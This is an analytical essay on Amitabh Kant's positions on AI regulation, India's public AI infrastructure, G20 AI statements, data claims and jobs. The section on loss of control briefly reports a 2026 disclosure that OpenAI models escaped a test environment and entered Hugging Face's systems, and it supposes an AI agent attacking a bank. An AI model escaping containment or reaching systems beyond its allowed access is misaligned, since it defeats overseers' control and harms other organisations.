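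Ajay Kumar, a former Indian defence secretary, wanted much firmer rules. In *Regulation.ai@India* (2024), he noted that India had taken nearly five years longer than the European Union to pass a data protection law, and warned against a similar delay on AI. He proposed that independent professionals assess every AI application before release and place it in one of three risk classes. Developers of limited-risk applications would certify their own compliance with good practice. For moderate-risk applications, a regulator would set standards and outside auditors would periodically check compliance. High-risk applications would need detailed official scrutiny before release, and those that could seriously affect human life, national sovereignty or public order would run only under government supervision, with a person involved in their decisions.

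Kumar shared some of Kant's concerns. He wanted few restrictions on developing AI for legitimate purposes and opposed creating new inspectors. Without them, it would be hard to scrutinize every high-risk system in detail unless existing regulators had spare staff. But he also wanted clear liability for developers and the companies that use their systems, records that investigators could examine, and compensation for people who suffer harm, none of which a statement of principles can provide by itself.

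By August 2026, the government was already moving towards a law, and the case for one had changed. In *India's AI Reckoning*, Jain and Tiwari (2026) called for comprehensive legislation that drew on the EU and South Korea but gave more attention to workers. They wanted retraining, some form of income support, and a requirement that regulators approve AI-led automation in healthcare and finance before companies introduced it. They also worried that India mostly uses AI that others build. Kant's list in Goa included neither job losses nor dependence on foreign suppliers. An ethical framework for developers would do little about either, since a company can follow every principle on fairness and privacy and still replace its staff with AI.

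### The gap between Kant's premises and his conclusion

Kant's claim that technology outruns government is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute. Mehra similarly argued that a comprehensive law would quickly go out of date. But a general law can avoid this problem. A ban on refusing loans because of an applicant's sex applies whether the bank uses a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model to decide, and it does not need rewriting when the software changes. Kant's claim therefore supports broad rules over narrow ones, but it gives no reason to make them voluntary.

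Detecting harms early is a harder problem for his position. Suppose a bank's new lending model turns down women more often than men with the same income and repayment record. Each applicant sees only her own result. The bank could find the pattern by testing the model, but it has little reason to look for it and less reason to publish it. A government that wants to learn of such problems early would probably have to require testing and reporting, which is a form of regulation. And if governments are always behind the technology, as Kant said, they will also tend to spot its dangers late.

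Whether regulation stops innovation depends on the rule. In March 2024, MeitY briefly demanded that platforms get permission before offering untested models. This could well have delayed products, and small companies would have found it hardest to comply. By contrast, the common rules of India's payment system, UPI, are part of what makes its competing apps useful. Neither report of the Goa speech includes evidence from Kant on how much innovation regulation prevents.

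Kant was more careful in January 2026, when he and Kapoor wrote about regulation in general for the magazine Business World. They argued that reform "is not about less regulation; it is about better regulation". They counted 69,233 compliance requirements for Indian companies across 1,536 laws. They wanted regulators to compare the costs and benefits of several options before making a rule, to separate rule-making from enforcement and judgment, and to match the burden on a company to the risk it poses. But they also praised South Korea for halving its regulations within a year, so they wanted less regulation too.

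The column does not mention AI, but its proposals would help with the weak points of the Goa speech. Cost-benefit studies could test the claim that a given rule would hold back innovation, and rules matched to risk would be fairly similar to Kumar's three classes.

In February 2026 Kant spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, mostly about unequal access to AI. The Statesman's *Amitabh Kant urges Global South including India to build indigenous AI models* (2026) describes the event as a panel on "AI for India's Next Billion". According to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026), he rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are at odds, and said the real divide was between people with and without access to AI. The article adds that "smart guardrails" can enable innovation while ensuring accountability, especially in fields such as financial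 markets that need human oversight.

That sentence is unattributed and not in quotation marks. It is probably Kant's view, because it directly follows a paraphrase of him, but another speaker, Arunabha Ghosh of the research organisation CEEW, also talked about guardrails. If the view is Kant's, he had moved somewhat away from his warning that more regulation means more danger to innovation. Only his emphasis would have changed, because he had accepted an ethical framework in 2023. The reference to human oversight in finance is more specific than anything in the reports from Goa, but he does not call for an AI law in either report of the panel.

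### From Rio to Chapel Hill

At their next summit, in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, the G20 leaders kept the phrase "pro-innovation" but weakened their promise and strengthened the language on risk. They wrote that they would "seek to promote" a pro-innovation approach, whereas in New Delhi they had said they "will pursue" it. The approach would now "limit risks while enabling us to benefit" from AI. This is stronger than the earlier wording about taking risks into account, since a government can take a risk into account and then do nothing about it.

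Under Brazil's presidency, the leaders also recognised the UN's role in cooperation on AI and the need to hear from both developed and developing countries. They repeated the New Delhi safeguards, added data governance, and reaffirmed the 2019 principles and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. In a separate paragraph, they encouraged companies to consult workers when introducing new technology.

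In Johannesburg in November 2025, the G20 left "pro-innovation" out of the section on AI. The leaders recalled their commitments from New Delhi and Rio, so they did not withdraw the earlier promise. They kept the full list of safeguards but promised "further discussions" without specifying that these would be on international governance. Most of the new material concerned Africa's access to computing power, training and data. The G20 cannot have dropped the phrase "pro-innovation" to satisfy the United States, which boycotted the summit.

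The "pro-innovation" wording returned in 2026, under the American presidency. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, and "Pro-Innovation Policy Frameworks" was the first of six parts of the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026). According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), the American hosts were pressing members to avoid new rules and new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety".

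Ministers also agreed on the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which supply much of the detail missing from the New Delhi text. Under the principles, governments should apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate and save new regulation for problems those rules cannot adequately handle. They should weigh what would be lost by delaying or forgoing a technology. They should also offer "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials in which a company is exempt from some rules, and use the results to improve regulation. For example, a hospital could try out a diagnostic tool with a limited number of patients while the regulator watched for errors. Such trials would give officials some of the early warning Kant wanted, though only about products whose makers took part.

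The Carolina Principles are closer to Kant's argument in Goa than the 2023 declaration was. Their instruction to regulators about the cost of delay reflects his worry about lost innovation. The ministers also dropped the list of eleven safeguards. They mentioned privacy, data protection, fundamental freedoms and "trustworthy" AI, but not bias, explainability or human oversight. They only "acknowledged" the 2019 principles, which leaders had earlier reaffirmed.

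The United States did not get everything it wanted, as the ministers did not rule out new oversight bodies. They also called on each member to develop its own policies while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, called the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). As in New Delhi, members could agree more easily because they remained free to set different policies. India could pass the AI law it began considering that summer and still cite the Carolina Principles, provided the law covered gaps in existing statutes.

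The wording may still matter. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, pointed out that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but that governments cite its language when they act at home. Ministers issued the Chapel Hill statement, and the leaders have not yet adopted their own text. When the leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026), they could still restore the safeguards that their ministers left out.

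## Kant's case since 2025 for AI as public infrastructure

Kant set out his current position on AI at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, eight months after he left government. He shared a 55-minute session with several other speakers, according to CEEW's *AI for the Next Billion* (2026), so he could only sketch his argument.

People in the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) use foreign chatbots in great numbers, and Kant began by saying that their data makes the models better. Business Today's *Models are getting refined on our data* (2026) quoted him as saying that the companies will then "sell you products at a very high cost tomorrow". He concluded that developing countries should build models on their own data, and that companies should compete on top of an open public layer.

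Suppose a woman in Lucknow asks ChatGPT in Hindi about a crop loan, gets a clumsy answer, and rephrases the question until the answer is useful. If OpenAI trains on the exchange, its next model may handle such questions better for everyone. She got her answer for free, and the company can sell the improvement. One conversation is worth almost nothing, but a hundred million people's conversations could be worth a great deal.

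Kant wanted AI to work in many languages, because otherwise it would "cut out a large section of the population" (quoted in Sharma (2026), *Global South should make own AI models using local data*). He also wanted it to be cheap and usable on slow connections, according to The Tribune's *Kant pitches AI as India's next leap in public infrastructure*. More broadly, he worried about inequality, and said that if AI produces an unequal society, "we have failed" (Asianet Newsable (2026)).

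There is little sign so far of the high prices Kant warned about. OpenAI made its ChatGPT Go plan free in India for a year from 4 November 2025, Deccan Herald reported in *ChatGPT powers India's AI leap*. However, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, told Kant's panel that a $20 monthly subscription was expensive for many people, according to Outlook Business. Kant was also predicting what companies would charge once people depended on them. His warning is more convincing for public services than for personal subscriptions, because a state government that has built its school tutoring around one supplier's model would find it much harder to leave than a student who can switch chatbots in a minute.

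### Where the comparison with digital payments breaks down

Kant's model for the public layer is India's digital public infrastructure, which he said had let the country "leapfrog 50 years of progress in seven years". Reporters quoted him as wanting a "digital public identity" in AI. This was probably a slip for "infrastructure", the word he used nine days later at a sustainability conference. There he said that researchers and start-ups must have access to the technology, according to ThePrint's *AI could widen inequalities if not used for betterment of society, sustainability* (2026).

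Kant has been vague about what the layer would contain. The best clues are in a December 2025 speech in Mumbai, where he called for better access to anonymised data and larger public marketplaces for computing power (IANS's *Amitabh Kant warns India risks falling behind without sovereign AI infrastructure*).

Shared data would work much like UPI, India's payment system. Once someone has collected recordings of spoken Bhojpuri, any number of companies can use them at almost no extra cost. The same is true of an open model, which anyone can copy. Running the model is less like UPI, because an AI system has to compute every answer afresh on expensive chips, while a UPI payment consists of a few short messages between banks.

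If 500 million people each asked a public AI service four questions a day, and one chip could answer 5,000 questions an hour, the service would need about 17,000 chips running day and night. At the IndiaAI Mission's price of about Rs 65 an hour per chip, they would cost some Rs 9.5 billion a year, nearly half of the Mission's average annual budget. The real rate varies enormously with the model, and one that needed ten times as much computing per answer would take far more chips than the 38,000 the Mission has.

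A free service would need a larger subsidy as more people used it, while charging users would first drive away the poorest, whom Kant most wants AI to reach. Executives at another summit session argued that DPI would have to come with lower costs for running models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Open Networks, DPIs Are Key to Scaling Social Impact* (2026).

Kant's answer in December was "massive private sector investment and foreign direct investment". He compared India's stock of about 30,000 advanced chips with the roughly five million that OpenAI and Nvidia planned to install together. He also proposed that foreign models run on computers in India and that no user data leave the country. This would bring in data centres and make it easier for Indian authorities to enforce privacy rules. But a foreign company could still train its model on Indian conversations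 inside India and own the improved version, which Kant objects to. In October 2026 the Hindi newspaper Patrika asked in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) whether India would own the technology or become a "digital back office" for foreign companies.

The comparison with DPI works better for getting people to use AI than for producing it. Voice&Data's *Nilekani and Amodei debate AI diffusion in India* (2026) describes a summit session on why institutions adopt AI slowly even as models improve quickly. The speakers, Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, drew on India's experience with UPI and Aadhaar, its digital identity system. India has already brought banks and shopkeepers onto common systems, and an AI service for rural clinics would need similar work.

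### AI's energy use and the comparison with Japan

At the sustainability conference Kant called AI an "energy guzzler" and said that it already "consumes more energy than the whole of Japan". This greatly overstates AI's consumption. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that all the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. It projected that they would use about 945 by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now.

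Kant seems to have taken a projection for 2030 as a fact about the present. The projection also covers all data centres, including those that store email and stream films. It compares their electricity use with Japan's, but Japan's total energy use, which includes petrol and gas, is much higher.

His concern is reasonable, since the agency expected demand to more than double in six years. He wanted AI to run on renewable power and said this would require better electricity grids. That condition matters for his own plans, because he has since welcomed the almost $200 billion of data centres he expects in India.

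### Does India give ChatGPT 33 per cent more data than the United States?

Kant told the summit that India provides ChatGPT with "33 per cent more data" than the United States. Business Today and Asianet Newsable quoted him directly. Outlook Business reported that India contributes nearly 33 per cent of the data that global companies use to refine their models. This is a much bigger claim and probably the reporter's mistake.

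Eleven weeks earlier, in Mumbai, Kant had used the same number when he said that ChatGPT reportedly had about 33 per cent more monthly users in India than in the United States. The number may have come from app downloads. Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs* (2025) reported that India accounted for 13.7 per cent of all installations of the app and the United States for 10.3 per cent, which makes India's share 33 per cent larger. The match does not prove that Kant used this source. If he did, the number changed from a comparison of installations to one of users, and then to one of data.

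Estimates differ on which country has the most ChatGPT users. Bank of America estimated that India had 145 million monthly users, over 16 per cent of the total, and called it ChatGPT's largest market (BestMediaInfo's *Rising use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity makes India largest LLM market*). That analysis came out on 17 December (IANS's *India now largest market in world in AI model adoption*), two weeks after the Mumbai speech. In February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said India had 100 million weekly users out of about 800 million worldwide, second to the United States (TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market*). Both could be right if India has more occasional users than the United States.

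If India and the United States had the same number of weekly users, each Indian user would have to supply a third more data than each American user for Kant's claim to hold. If the United States had 120 million users and India had 100 million, each Indian user would have to supply 60 per cent more.

In mid-2025 Americans sent about 330 million of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. Measured in messages, the claim would require Indians to send a third more, or about 440 million a day, which is 4.4 for each of India's 100 million weekly users. The world average was then about 3.6, based on the 700 million weekly users in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Indians may well send more than the average, but Americans have probably increased their use since then. If American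 use had grown by half by the time of Kant's speech, each Indian user would have needed to send 6.6 messages a day.

Outlook Business's version is much less plausible. India has about an eighth of ChatGPT's weekly users, so the average Indian user would have to provide about three and a half times as much data as the average user elsewhere for India to supply 33 per cent of ChatGPT's data.

All of these figures measure use rather than training data. A language model first learns from huge collections of existing text. Companies may later use conversations to refine it, but they can choose which ones to include and give some more weight than others. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) covers users' ages, topics and tools, but not how much training data comes from India. Kant's figure is therefore unproven, but India is clearly one of the two largest sources of ChatGPT conversations, which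 is enough to support his argument.

After English, the leading languages on ChatGPT are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). No Indian language is among them despite India's huge number of users, so presumably many Indians write in English, and those conversations do little to improve a model's Tamil or Marathi. This is a better argument for deliberately collecting Indian-language data than the 33 per cent figure.

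### Objections to calling countries "data rich"

Kant sees India's data as both a strength and something foreign companies exploit. The journalist Karen Hao (2026) rejects this way of thinking in *Data Rich*, arguing that calling poorer countries "data rich" encourages them to repeat a colonial bargain, in which they offer data, minerals and labour for a place in the supply chain while rich countries keep most of the gains. She shares Kant's fear that companies will sell people's data back to them, but she wants countries other than the United States and China to stop trying to copy Silicon Valley's large models.

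Her example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built a speech-recognition tool to transcribe its archive. It consulted the community throughout and refused to give the data to large technology companies. Small models like this are cheap to run, which avoids much of the cost problem with Kant's public layer, but each does only one job. A tutor that can answer any question a pupil asks needs a more general model, which someone has to fund.

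A Bloomberg column carried by ThePrint, *India is the AI world's most valuable unpaid intern*, suggested bargaining instead. India could ask foreign companies for public computing power, access to advanced chips and training for researchers, and make them disclose what kinds of data they use. The government's main leverage would be access to the Indian market, because Indians hand over their data themselves, in conversations with a service they like. Kant's rule that foreign models must run on computers in India would be one way to use that leverage.

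Indian model developers have the most to gain from this argument. In November 2026 Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian start-up Sarvam AI, compared exporting data to the colonial trade in which India sold raw cotton and bought back finished cloth (Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026)).

### From building Indian models to leading at "some nodes"

Kant has consistently said that India can still succeed in AI, but he has changed his mind about what success means. In early 2025, while still G20 sherpa, he said that those who "democratise AI" would win the race, not those who build expensive models. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had produced a competitive model despite American restrictions on chip exports. He took this as evidence that good engineering could help India leapfrog too, and added, "We cannot be colonies of the USA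 and China" (Outlook Business' *India Can't be US, China's Colony*). He was objecting to dependence on either country more than arguing in detail against the export limits.

In May 2025 Kant said that the race had only just started and that India should build foundation models, according to NewKerala's *India must build AI models to solve world challenges* (2025). By December he was more worried about hardware, but he argued that those who come second can sometimes "build faster, learn smarter", as Google did when it overtook earlier search engines. In July 2026 he went further and said that the first mover never wins, Open Magazine reported. Google is an awkward example for that claim because, although it was not first, its rivals struggled for decades to catch up once it was ahead.

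In July Kant also said that India could not be "a champion of everything" and should lead at "some nodes" of the AI supply chain, such as talent, data and data centres powered by renewable energy. Hao had criticised almost the same strategy in February, that of countries trying to make themselves indispensable to the supply chain.

On 21 August he conceded that the "world of large language model" might be over for India, given the lead of the United States and China. "The application world is open to India," he said, and predicted that the country would provide 22 per cent of the world's data (Business Today's *'India has not lost the AI race,' says Amitabh Kant* (2026)).

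This is hard to reconcile with his speech at the summit six months earlier. If Indian companies build farming or health applications on American models, they will be buying back the kind of product he had warned about. They could avoid some of this by building on open models they run themselves, an approach he has often favoured, but then they would depend on foreign developers for new versions.

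Kant's later position is closer to India's actual situation. India has its own models, including Sarvam's, which the IndiaAI Mission has funded. But The Week's *India needs more than a summit* (2026) described the country as a consumer rather than a creator of AI, despite its enormous use of ChatGPT. In June, Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race* (2026) raised doubts about the country's chips, data centres and research.

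### His answer on jobs

At the summit Kant said that AI would create different kinds of jobs without job losses (Lokmat Times' *AI will change way of life* (2026)). In August he argued that earlier technologies had created more jobs than they replaced and that "you just need new skills". He pointed to a shortage of AI engineers and data scientists, and wanted India to overhaul its curriculum. By then he had spent nine months as a director of upGrad, which sells such training.

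Even if Kant is right about the total number of jobs, the gains may not go to the people who lose theirs. A call-centre worker in Pune who loses her job at 45 cannot simply become a machine-learning engineer, and changes to school curricula will come too late for her. The historical argument also assumes that people displaced by AI will find other work they can do better or more cheaply than AI. This becomes less certain as AI learns to do more kinds of work, including the new jobs. Kant's optimism about jobs is also hard to reconcile with his warning that AI could make society highly unequal.

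### Loss of control and the calls to slow AI

Reports of these speeches and interviews contain no remarks from Kant on humans losing control of AI, on superintelligence, or on slowing AI development. Most are short news stories, so he may have discussed these subjects elsewhere. All predate September 2026, when Amodei called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and the head of Google DeepMind supported him. But OpenAI had already disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (MK, 2026, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*).

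These risks might get less attention in India because the country is not yet pushing the limits of AI, according to analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026). They said wider adoption and its consequences are therefore more immediate concerns. Kant's emphasis on access, languages and skills fits this view.

Other Indian writers have taken the risks of advanced AI more seriously. MK wanted India to argue for a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the leading companies. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), whose title refers to the Indian principle of non-violence, argued that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence.

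The most advanced AI models can harm India even if India does not build them. An AI agent developed in California could attack an Indian bank, and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, has warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud (Chatterjee, 2026, in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*). Wider adoption of AI also creates more targets for such attacks.

A public layer of the kind Kant wants could increase or reduce this risk. If clinics, schools and farm advisers all relied on one shared model, a fault or a successful attack could affect all of them at once. But the government would also have one place to test the model before release and withdraw it if something went wrong.
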